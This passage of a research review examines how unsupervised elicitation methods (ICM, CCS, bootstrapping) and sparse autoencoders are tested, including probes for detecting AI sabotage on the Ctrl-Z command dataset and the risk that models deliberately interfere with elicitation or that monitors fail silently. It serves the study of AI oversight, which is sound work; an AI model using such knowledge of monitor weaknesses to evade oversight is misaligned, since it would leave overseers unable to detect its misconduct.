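The search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 with a probability of 61 percent at the start, but only about 2 percent by the thousandth step. Accepting such changes early helps it escape a poor start. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

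The researchers then fine-tuned models on the labels ICM produced. The table shows accuracy in percent on new examples, with CCS for comparison.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
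| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | – |

The reference labels are correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each label is one person's judgement. Models are much better at the blog task than people, who scored about 60 percent.

ICM also worked at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used it to train a reward model, which scores replies during further training, and then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

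In another comparison, the researchers added random mistakes to correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as ICM's. Models did better with ICM's labels, probably because those labels fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes are likely to be systematic, which makes them harder to spot.

ICM cannot find a concept that isn't already prominent, or *salient*, to the model. To show this, the researchers pretended to like only poems that mention the sun and asked which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, since nothing in the model connects a poem's quality with the sun. A person would notice this failure quickly, but it would be much harder to notice if the model had a salient concept close to the intended one, such as what most people believe.

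A later paper, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), gives a simpler explanation for part of ICM's success. Showing the model a few examples with random labels recovered 53 to 93 percent of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones. The examples seem to help mainly by showing what the task is. The paper also tests *bootstrapping*, in which the model's answers from one round become the examples for the next. With contradictions removed after each round, bootstrapping recovered 83 to 100 percent of the gap.

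They also found that the TruthfulQA experiment had used the correct labels indirectly. Its consistency rule required two answers to the same question to have the same label whenever their true labels matched. If one answer was obviously false, the rule could force the correct label onto the other answers to that question.

When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the drop, but identifying the peak requires correct labels.

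*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. In this theory, the supervision comes from pretraining, so coherent answers tend to be accurate when the pretrained model's expectations closely match the process that generates the right answers. The theorem covers a close relative of ICM rather than ICM itself, but it suggests that these methods may fail where people have written the same mistake many times, because a model trained on their text may score the mistake as more coherent than the truth.

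### Training on easier questions

The main alternative to label-free search is to use the labels that people can provide. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* means training a model or probe on questions people can answer and hoping it also works on harder ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) applies this idea to evaluators, which learn to judge solutions to easy problems and are then used to select solutions to hard ones or to train models to solve them.

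*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on easy questions with models trained on hard ones, testing both on hard questions. Training on easy questions usually produced 70 to 100 percent of the improvement that training on hard questions did. For example, high-school science questions prepared a model for college questions almost as well as college questions did. The researchers suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, both easy and hard.

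Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, were less optimistic. They used the results of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, divided each benchmark into ten levels, and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. The benefit of fine-tuning shrank as the gap between the training and test levels grew, and sometimes the model did worse than it had before fine-tuning.

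The results disagree partly because the studies define "hard" differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures such as school grade, while Kordi and colleagues measured what models find hard and found that it was only weakly related to human difficulty. Human difficulty matters more for elicitation, because the aim is to get answers to questions that people cannot label but the model can answer. The pessimistic results are therefore less worrying than they first appear, although some questions will be hard for both people and models.

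A deeper problem is that people can only label a question as easy if they know the answer. Labels on easy questions can therefore show that a discovered variable isn't tracking bananas or punctuation, but they are much less useful for showing that it isn't tracking common belief.

### Features more salient than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on data with planted difficulties. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The methods included CCS, principal component analysis and bootstrapping. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it takes much less compute and gives similar accuracy. They trained their easy-to-hard probe on a very simple task, judging whether one number is larger than another.

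They also tested two possible improvements. The first was *ensembling*, which combines the scores of 128 or 256 probes in case at least one tracks the truth. An ensemble could weight each probe by how well it agreed with the others or by how well it did on the easy task. The second was to combine label-free and easy-to-hard methods, for example by training one probe on the CCS loss for hard questions and on correct labels for easy ones.

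The team used labels to choose the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary maths problems and to decide which end of a probe trained without labels meant "true". The scores are therefore somewhat better than a user without labels could expect.

To plant a competing feature, the team took pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one correct and one incorrect, and changed something about the pair at random. Mentioning in the prompt a professor who agreed with one of the solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and rewriting one in a different tense changed it by less than 2. The professor's opinion was presumably the most salient of these to the model.

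The same problem occurred with natural text. LIAR is a collection of political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from almost every method matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. This was true even of the easy-to-hard probe, which was trained on labels. Only ensembles of principal components avoided the problem.

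Those ensembles did not avoid this problem on Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the labels for explicit content. Normalising within clusters, which had helped with planted words in earlier work, made no appreciable difference on the maths problems with the professor.

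### Data with too few wrong answers

Someone checking an AI system's work for sabotage would expect nearly all of it to be harmless, so the training data would be badly unbalanced. CCS and principal component analysis should perform worse on such data, because normalisation removes the truth signal when every claim has the same label.

On maths problems, this was only partly true. Both methods did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but when all were incorrect, they did about as well as on balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising. The model may represent some wrong solutions as more obviously wrong than others, which would leave some variation along the truth direction even after normalisation. That would not explain why correct solutions behave differently.

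The more realistic test used Ctrl-Z, a set of ten-step sequences of computer commands. Some were ordinary work, and others downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75 AUROC, and only with the larger model, where it reached 0.87 compared with 0.67 for the smaller one. This probe is not trained on the unbalanced data, so the imbalance cannot affect it. Neither of the two hopes did as well, so adding a label-free search to the easy labels made the larger model's results worse.

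Scores were low even on balanced data. In a companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to other salient features, such as the length of the answer.

### Questions without a right answer

Some questions have no correct answer, or none that the model could know, and a good method should then give a middling score. To test this, the team mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They measured *relative confidence*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences among the maths solutions. If G is the set of scores for maths and P the set for politics, with averages μ_G and μ_P, it equals

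½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

A method gets 1 if it spreads out the maths scores and gives every opinion the same score in the middle, and 0.5 if it treats the two subjects alike. If both sets of scores have a variance of 1 but their averages are 4 apart, it gets 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 + 4) = 0.1, because it is mostly separating maths from politics.

Every label-free and easy-to-hard method, including the ensembles and combinations, scored below 0.6, although some ranked the maths solutions well (AUROC above 0.8). CCS had largely learned to tell the two subjects apart. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

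The researchers acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic, and a method might handle doubtful questions better if they looked like the others. But the result for bootstrapping does not depend on the contrast between subjects. The model treated opinions as facts, and each round of its own answers gave it more examples of doing so.

### Difficulties nobody planted

The researchers know the right answers, as they do with simulated cells, and can change one thing while keeping everything else the same. In the professor, punctuation and tense tests, they used the same kind of problem and the same model each time, so they could attribute the differences in accuracy to the added feature. A low score on an ordinary dataset might instead mean the questions were too hard.

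As in the trajectory benchmark, no method was best in every case. Ensembles of principal components did best on political statements, bootstrapping on news comments, and the easy-to-hard probe on computer commands. To choose a method, a user would need to know which difficulty was present, and finding that out may require the labels they don't have.

Testing one difficulty at a time shows little about how the difficulties interact. A user who suspects that a dataset is unbalanced could ask the model for rough labels and use them to select a more balanced sample. Canavan and colleagues point out that this could fail because of the other two difficulties. If the rough labels follow political leaning, for example, the new sample will be balanced by politics instead of truth.

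The larger weakness is that researchers can only plant difficulties they have thought of. Even these datasets contain some that got in by accident. In Ctrl-Z, 58 percent of the safe sequences contain at least one command written by a weaker language model, while none of the malicious ones do. A probe that detected only the weaker model's commands would have an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79, which is higher than nearly every method achieved on the unbalanced data. The researchers report this difference between the two groups, but a user with unlabelled data would have no easy way to find it.

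The tests also don't cover models that deliberately interfere with elicitation. Quirky models give wrong answers, but their training didn't reward hiding the right ones from a probe.

In real use, a failure may give no sign. The bootstrapping run that marked every liberal answer as correct would have looked successful to anyone who didn't have the correct answers, since its labels were confident and followed a consistent pattern. Canavan and colleagues warn that if people use such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that humans would miss, they may not learn that it doesn't work until it fails catastrophically.

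## Sparse autoencoders on simulated activations

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for thousands of variables at once, so they cannot plant a competing variable for each one as they did for truth. Instead, they can choose a complete set of features, build artificial activations from them, and check which features the SAE finds, much as the biologists did with simulated cells.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

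An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of coefficients z, one for each latent, and a decoder, which turns the coefficients into an approximation ĥ of the original activation:

z = σ(W(h − b) + c) and ĥ = Dz + b.

D is the dictionary, whose columns are the latents' directions, W is another matrix of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. The function σ sets most coefficients to zero. In the standard version it is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises the average of

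‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 sparsity penalty. The columns of D usually have length 1, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns.

The L1 penalty also makes correct coefficients too small. If one latent matches a feature of strength s perfectly, training minimises (s − z)² + λz, and the best value of z is s − λ/2. With s = 1 and λ = 0.2, the coefficient is 0.9 instead of 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the penalty rewards smaller coefficients even when the same latents fire. Several newer types therefore control the number of active latents, called L0, in other ways:

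- **TopK** keeps the k largest coefficients for each activation and sets the rest to zero.
- **BatchTopK** keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch of activations, so k is only the average number per activation.
- **JumpReLU** learns a threshold for each latent and sets any value below it to zero.
- **Matryoshka** SAEs contain nested dictionaries. In one with 4,096 latents, for example, the first 128, the first 512 and the first 2,048 may each have to reconstruct the activation without the rest. This pushes general features towards the front.
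- **Matching Pursuit** has no separate encoder. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, picks the best fit for what remains, and repeats this k times.

### When the wrong latents reconstruct perfectly

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂, each of length 1, and always fire together with the same strength s. Their joint contribution to an activation is

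s·f₁ + s·f₂ = √2·s × (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

A single latent along (f₁ + f₂)/√2 reconstructs s(f₁ + f₂) exactly, although its cosine similarity to each feature is only 1/√2, or about 0.71. Its loss is lower than that of the two correct latents, because one coefficient of 1.41s has a smaller L1 penalty than two coefficients of s.

If truth and common belief almost always coincide in the training text, an SAE may blend them into one feature. That feature would be a poor basis for an alignment monitor, though the blending does little harm when the two never differ.

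*Feature absorption* is a related failure that occurs when one feature never fires without another. Text about dogs is also about animals, so the correct code for it has two active latents, "animal" and "dog". An SAE can activate one latent instead of two by learning a single direction for animal and dog together and using the plain "animal" latent only for other animals. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) describes the resulting "animal" latent as "animal-except-dog".

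The direction of that latent can be exactly right even though the latent does not fire for dogs. If a fifth of the animals in the text are dogs, the latent has a precision of 100 percent, because it fires only for animals, and a recall of 80 percent, because it misses the dogs. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.89. A researcher who looked only at the text that activates it would see many kinds of animal and might not notice that dogs were missing.

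*Feature hedging* happens when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, and some of those features are correlated. Suppose there is only one latent for f₁ and f₂, and f₂ fires in a fraction p of the cases where f₁ does, but never alone. If both have strength 1 and the latent's direction makes an angle θ with f₁, the smallest possible average squared error is

(1 − p) sin²θ + p(1 − sin 2θ).

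With p = ½, a latent that points exactly along f₁ has an error of 0.50. The error is lowest, at about 0.19, when the latent turns 32 degrees towards f₂, which reduces its cosine with f₁ to 0.85. This error doesn't include a sparsity penalty, so removing the penalty would not prevent hedging.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of SAE on simulated activations with 100 dimensions. They drew 3,200 feature directions at random and made each activation by summing the features that fired, about 20 on average, at varying strengths. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the true number of features and the average number that fired.

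In one version, every feature fired in 0.625 percent of activations. In the other, the rates had a long tail, from about 6 percent down to about 3 in a million. The researchers measured each feature's recovery by its cosine similarity to the nearest latent. They also measured *explained variance*, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

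| SAE type | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, long-tailed rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal rates, the three unsuccessful types still explained about 67 percent of the variance. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. With long-tailed rates, all four types explained about 71 percent, so explained variance did not show that TopK had found several times as many features as the others.

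These percentages are unimpressive because, by a rough calculation, even directions unrelated to the features could explain most of the variance if an algorithm chose among them well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the part along that direction removes about 12 percent of the activation's squared length. If each of 20 steps removed 12 percent of what was left, about 8 percent (0.88²⁰) would remain, though later steps would probably remove somewhat less.

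Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This limit did not quite match the data, because the true number of active features varied between activations, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK more realistically allows for this variation, but its recovery was far worse.

### Too few examples or the wrong method

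TopK recovered nearly every feature when all features fired at equal rates, so those data contained enough information, and the other autoencoder types failed there because of their method. The long-tail results are harder to interpret, because the rarest features would fire only about three times in a million activations, which is probably too few for any method to find them.

But most of the missing features were much more common than that. The SAEs recovered features roughly in order of frequency, so recovering 8 percent would correspond to finding only those that fire more than about once in 35 activations. Recovering 43 percent, as TopK did, would include features that fire about once in 1,100. All four types learned from the same kind of data, so a lack of examples cannot explain why three of them missed the features that fire at rates between these two.

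In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) varied the number of features and the imbalance in their firing rates across 16 simulated settings. Each setting had 768 dimensions, about 60 active features and a million training activations. The table shows the average cosine between true and learned directions when all the features fired equally often. Each learned direction could match only one feature.

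| True features | SAE with L1 penalty | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Even with 12,288 features, each fired about 4,900 times in the training data. TopK did worse than the older L1 type as the number of features grew, so its advantage in the 3,200-feature experiment does not hold in general.

Choi and colleagues also introduced a method that replaces the encoder with *sparse coding*, which searches for the best coefficients separately for each activation. The method then re-estimates the chosen coefficients without the L1 penalty to undo the shrinkage. It also discourages latents that fire together from having similar directions. The method recovered almost all the features in all 16 settings, so a million activations were enough. However, even the rarest feature in the most unbalanced setting fired about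 490 times, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would recover features that fire three times in a million activations.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a single encoder step may be too simple to find the best coefficients even when the dictionary is correct. Replacing the encoder after training helps only if the dictionary is already good. Re-optimising the L1 type's coefficients raised their average correlation with the true ones from 0.83 to 0.98 with 3,072 features, but only from 0.16 to 0.17 with 12,288. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also found that the dictionary was the main limit in its simulations. With 5,000 latents, a simpler form of sparse coding failed too, with an average cosine of about 0.25.

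Another possibility is that SAEs learn rare features too slowly. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts a latent's direction according to the average over a batch of activations. A feature that fires once in 10,000 activations contributes a hundredth as much to that average as one that fires once in 100, so its latent learns about a hundred times more slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao et al., 2026) proved that a different learning rule can remove this dependence on frequency. In simulations, the paper's method detected rare features with few misses or false positives and needed far fewer training samples than standard SAEs.

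Longer training might therefore recover some of the tail. Choi and colleagues passed through their million activations five times, much less training than some simulated benchmarks recommend. But longer training does not always help. Plascencia trained L1 SAEs on 256 features in 64 dimensions, and none of 200 runs recovered all the features, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. In one setting, doubling training from 200,000 to 400,000 updates raised the median best cosine from 0.727 to 0.729.

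The SAEs in that experiment activated too many latents. When the features fired independently, about 8 were active at a time, but the SAE activated about 120 latents. With more active latents than dimensions, there are many ways to reconstruct the same activation, so good reconstruction is very weak evidence that the directions are right. In theory, merging paired features gives the lowest possible loss, but none of the runs merged them, so knowing the best solution to the training objective is not enough to predict what training will find.

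Real models provide less direct evidence. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in one series of SAEs, the accuracy of reading a concept from a single latent was about 0.72 after training on 5 million tokens and 0.71 after 500 million. Tests like this usually involve common concepts, such as sentiment or programming language, so they may not show whether more data helped with rare ones.

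### Whether agreement between runs indicates recovery

Researchers can also use simulated data to test proxy metrics, including stability. Choi and colleagues trained each SAE with three random seeds and compared the agreement between runs with the recovery of the true features. Across methods and settings, agreement and recovery had a correlation of 0.90 for the dictionary and 0.99 for the coefficients, so stability appears to be an excellent substitute for ground truth.

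But the features in these simulations fired independently, so the data did not include the most worrying case, in which every run learns the same blend of two features that fire together. The correlation may also be partly due to difficulty, since easy settings improve both scores. Duplicate latents can also inflate agreement. When the researchers removed near-duplicates from one version of their method, agreement between its dictionaries on a real vision model fell from 0.85 to 0.78.

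### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic simulator, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. To make an activation, the program follows five steps:

1. It draws a Gaussian random number for each feature. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to fire together.
2. Each feature fires if its number is above a threshold, which is higher for rarer features. A feature that should fire 5 percent of the time, for example, has a threshold of about 1.64.
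3. Each firing feature receives a strength, typically between 4 and 5.
4. The program applies a hierarchy. "Golden retriever" can fire only if "dog" does, and "dog" only if "animal" does. At most one child of each parent can fire, and its strength increases with the parent's.
5. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength, adds the results, and adds a constant offset.

The hierarchy has 128 trees containing 10,880 of the features. Each parent has four children, and each tree has three levels below the top. The specified firing rates range from 40 percent to 0.05 percent, and about 34 features fire at once. The correlations from the first step are weak, typically about 0.05 in either direction under the default settings, so most of the dependence between features comes from the hierarchy.

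The standard test trains an SAE with 4,096 latents on 200 million activations. Even the rarest features should fire about 100,000 times, so a lack of examples is unlikely to explain a failure. The SAE deliberately has fewer latents than there are features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the same of SAEs for real language models.

The benchmark's matching score pairs latents with true features one to one, choosing the pairs with the highest total cosine similarity, then averages their cosines. This is stricter than comparing each feature with its nearest latent, which would count a blend of two features twice. A random direction would have a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest feature, so a useless dictionary would score well above zero. A second score treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and calculates the F1 score of its firing. This can reveal absorption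 when the latent's direction is correct.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best matching and F1 scores, even though their reconstructions were poor. Their best F1 was about 0.88. Probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of the missing information was available in the activations. Allowing more latents to fire raised recall but lowered precision.

Matching Pursuit showed the opposite pattern, with the best reconstruction but poor matching and F1 scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied how much the feature directions overlapped by changing the number of dimensions. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit explained more variance but its matching and F1 scores fell, while other types of autoencoder explained less variance. At each step, Matching Pursuit picks the latent that best fits the remaining error, so it can use chance overlaps between directions to reduce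 that error. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, well-chosen random directions explained most of the variance.

Correlation had a similar but smaller effect. Strengthening the correlations between features raised explained variance for most types and slightly lowered F1. This is expected from the co-firing example, because blends reconstruct correlated features well but do not detect them separately.

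### Higher scores from automated research

The post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* describes how one of the benchmark's developers asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to improve the score by running experiments in a loop. With occasional suggestions from the researcher, Claude beat the previous F1 record of 0.88, reaching 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day. The matching score rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

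For one of the improvements, Claude adapted an algorithm from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning to refine the coefficients over a few steps instead of calculating them in one. With more than three steps, the latents tracked the true features less well, although explained variance increased. A commenter reported an F1 of 0.989 from a different method, which removes any active latent that contributes too little to the reconstruction. This is higher than the probes' average, which had seemed to be the highest achievable score.

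The matching score has a lower ceiling. The developer also trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature strengths, which ruled out encoder errors, and its matching score was still only about 0.87. The likely reason is hedging, in which the decoder can reduce its error by using each latent to cover parts of features that have no latent of their own. A better encoder cannot fix this, but a wider dictionary or a different loss might.

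The developer suspected that some of the gains were specific to this one simulator and had not confirmed any improvement on real models. The multi-step encoder seemed to break on language-model activations with the setting that worked best in simulation, and with a gentler setting its effect was hard to distinguish from noise.

### Testing the claim to be a lower bound

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a controlled lower-bound test. SAEs assume that features are linear directions that add together, and the simulated activations satisfy this assumption. They argue that an SAE that fails even when the assumption holds is unlikely to work on a real model.

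This follows only if the simulator is no harder than a real model in other ways, and it might be harder. Its features overlap about as much as a billion random features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Overlap falls as the number of dimensions grows, and the researchers calculate that even ten trillion features would overlap less in 6,000 dimensions than the simulator's do in 768. An SAE that fails on the simulator because of overlap might therefore do better on a much larger model. Matching Pursuit is the obvious candidate, although it also scores poorly in existing tests on real models.

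Choi and colleagues' results have the same problem. The L1 autoencoder's average cosine fell from 0.98 to 0.37 when only the number of features changed, and nobody knows which of those settings is closest to a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations or the overlap, because the true values for language models are unknown.

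An SAE may also fail because of how it was trained. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench with the settings from their own experiment. TopK did best, and Matryoshka did worst, with an average cosine of 0.31 or 0.38 depending on how many latents could fire. In the original benchmark, Matryoshka had beaten both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The two papers calculate their scores slightly differently, but this alone is unlikely to have reversed the order. The gains Claude found also show that a type of SAE can fail at first and improve a lot with better training.

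A poor score on the benchmark is still a good reason for caution, particularly if it persists across levels of overlap and training settings. When the researchers varied several properties of the simulator one at a time, Matryoshka usually had the best latents while Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction. But the simple L1 autoencoder had the best matching score when feature strengths varied widely.

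A good score is less informative about real models. The simulator's designers built in linear features, so recovering them cannot show that language models have them. If a model represents the days of the week as a loop, an SAE might divide the loop among several latents and still reconstruct it well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recognise this limit and recommend using the benchmark alongside tests on real models.

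### Familiar behaviour is not a gold standard

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their simulator is realistic because it reproduces several patterns seen in SAEs trained on language models. For example, JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally well, and SAE latents are worse detectors than probes trained with labels. Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction, as they do on *SAEBench*, a set of tests for real-model SAEs, where they also improve as the dictionary grows.

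These similarities are encouraging, but some were likely from the start. The developers built hierarchy, correlation and overlap into the simulator because earlier research had found that SAEs struggle with them. Matching Pursuit reconstructs activations well but learns poor latents, which is probably stronger evidence because no part of the simulator seems designed to produce that result.

The trajectory benchmark had a more demanding check, because its researchers could compare methods' scores on simulated cells with their scores on gold-standard data. SynthSAEBench's results are compared with proxy metrics from real models, because nobody has an independent list of those models' features. If those metrics give high scores to the wrong latents, a simulator could reproduce the pattern of scores and still be a poor guide to feature recovery. This is a serious possibility. Korznikov and colleagues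 found that SAEs with partly random components score nearly as well on several of these metrics, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) has used SynthSAEBench itself to audit such metrics.

Even a good match in overall behaviour would not guarantee reliable rankings. Some of the most realistic simulators in the single-cell study produced poor rankings of methods. A check closer to the trajectory benchmark's would measure how well SAEs' rankings on simulated activations predict their rankings on a trained network whose features researchers had established by other means.

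## Sparse autoencoders on real activations: controls, baselines and metrics

Researchers have to judge SAEs on real language models by proxy metrics. These usually measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations, how easily its latents can be described, how well a few latents predict a known concept, and whether editing latents changes the model's output as intended. Several studies have run null controls to see how high these scores can go when the learning they are supposed to detect is absent.

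### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had the model's weights from before training. The second replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. A separate control kept all the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

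The main score was *automated interpretability*. One language model reads text that activates a latent and describes what the latent responds to. A language model then receives this description and some text with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens activate the latent. A better description makes this judgment easier.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random ones overlapped, while the control with inconsistent tokens scored close to chance. Reconstruction metrics were also often similar for trained and random networks. The gap between trained and random networks was wider on the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer models found that interpretability scores separated the two. So the problem seems to get worse with size, at least within this family.

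A likely reason is that text is already sparse. Any given word or topic is absent from most passages, so a token's input vector may be a sum of a few features, x = Dz. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces (WD)z, which has the same sparse coefficients z but gives the features new directions. An SAE can therefore recover some of these features from an untrained network. In small simulations, random layers with nonlinear steps also seemed to preserve this sparse structure, and sometimes to strengthen it.

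If a latent fires on the word "average", a description that says so is accurate whether or not the network was trained. A high interpretability score is therefore good evidence that a latent follows a pattern in the text, but poor evidence that the model learned to represent it.

Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread across different tokens, and this measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the latents there are more abstract. In the random models, latents mostly kept to one or a few tokens. But the control with inconsistent tokens also had high entropy, so a high value can mean either abstraction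 or noise. The researchers call the measure preliminary and do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues put the randomness in the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on real activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with three baselines that had the same data and settings:

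- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change, apart from the threshold for firing. The directions in the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction starts at random and may move, but its cosine similarity to its starting point must stay at 0.8 or higher.

These baselines nearly match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The table gives averages over three seeds for the BatchTopK type.

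| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing test picks the latents that differ most between examples with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a classifier on them. Guessing scores 0.5, so a score of 0.69 closes about 87 percent of the gap between guessing and the trained SAE. Across three layers of two language models and two types of SAE, the best baseline closed between 75 and 99 percent of this gap. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track almost any common concept by chance.

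Still, the trained SAEs did better more often than the headline suggests. In one-sided tests, they were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three seeds per SAE, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

The causal editing test, RAVEL, measures whether an edit can change one fact about a subject without changing the others. For example, replacing some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the rest, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5 (0 for the change and 1 for preservation). At a later layer of Gemma, and in Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, whether trained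 or frozen. The near-ties in these settings are weak evidence that the baselines match trained SAEs, because even the trained SAEs could barely edit anything.

### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If r is a latent's random starting direction, training can move the latent to

d = 0.8r + 0.6v,

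where v is any direction of length 1 at right angles to r. In the 2,304 dimensions of these activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any particular feature. If training points v at that feature, the cosine rises to about 0.6.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can reach a given feature exactly is below one in 10³¹⁵. That is correct for exact alignment, but a latent with a cosine of 0.6 to the feature has still learned a great deal about it. Early in training, an ordinary SAE may not move much further from its starting point than the soft-frozen baseline does. A tenth of the way through training, the directions of the team's JumpReLU SAE still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting points, and the SAE explained 82 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end. The soft-frozen baseline is perhaps closer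 to an SAE stopped early than to a random dictionary.

Their own test of tighter limits shows that even small movements of the random directions can improve the results substantially. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a direction can turn by only 18 degrees, which gives it a component of up to 0.31 perpendicular to its starting direction. That SAE scored 0.68 on causal editing and explained 69 percent of the variance, compared with 0.56 and 43 percent for an SAE with the same kind of random directions held fixed.

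In every baseline, the half of the SAE that wasn't frozen still learned from real activations. This matters most for probing and interpretability, which use only the firing pattern and therefore only the encoder. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn useful patterns. The best version of the frozen decoder also wasn't purely random, because the team drew its directions to match the covariance of real activations.

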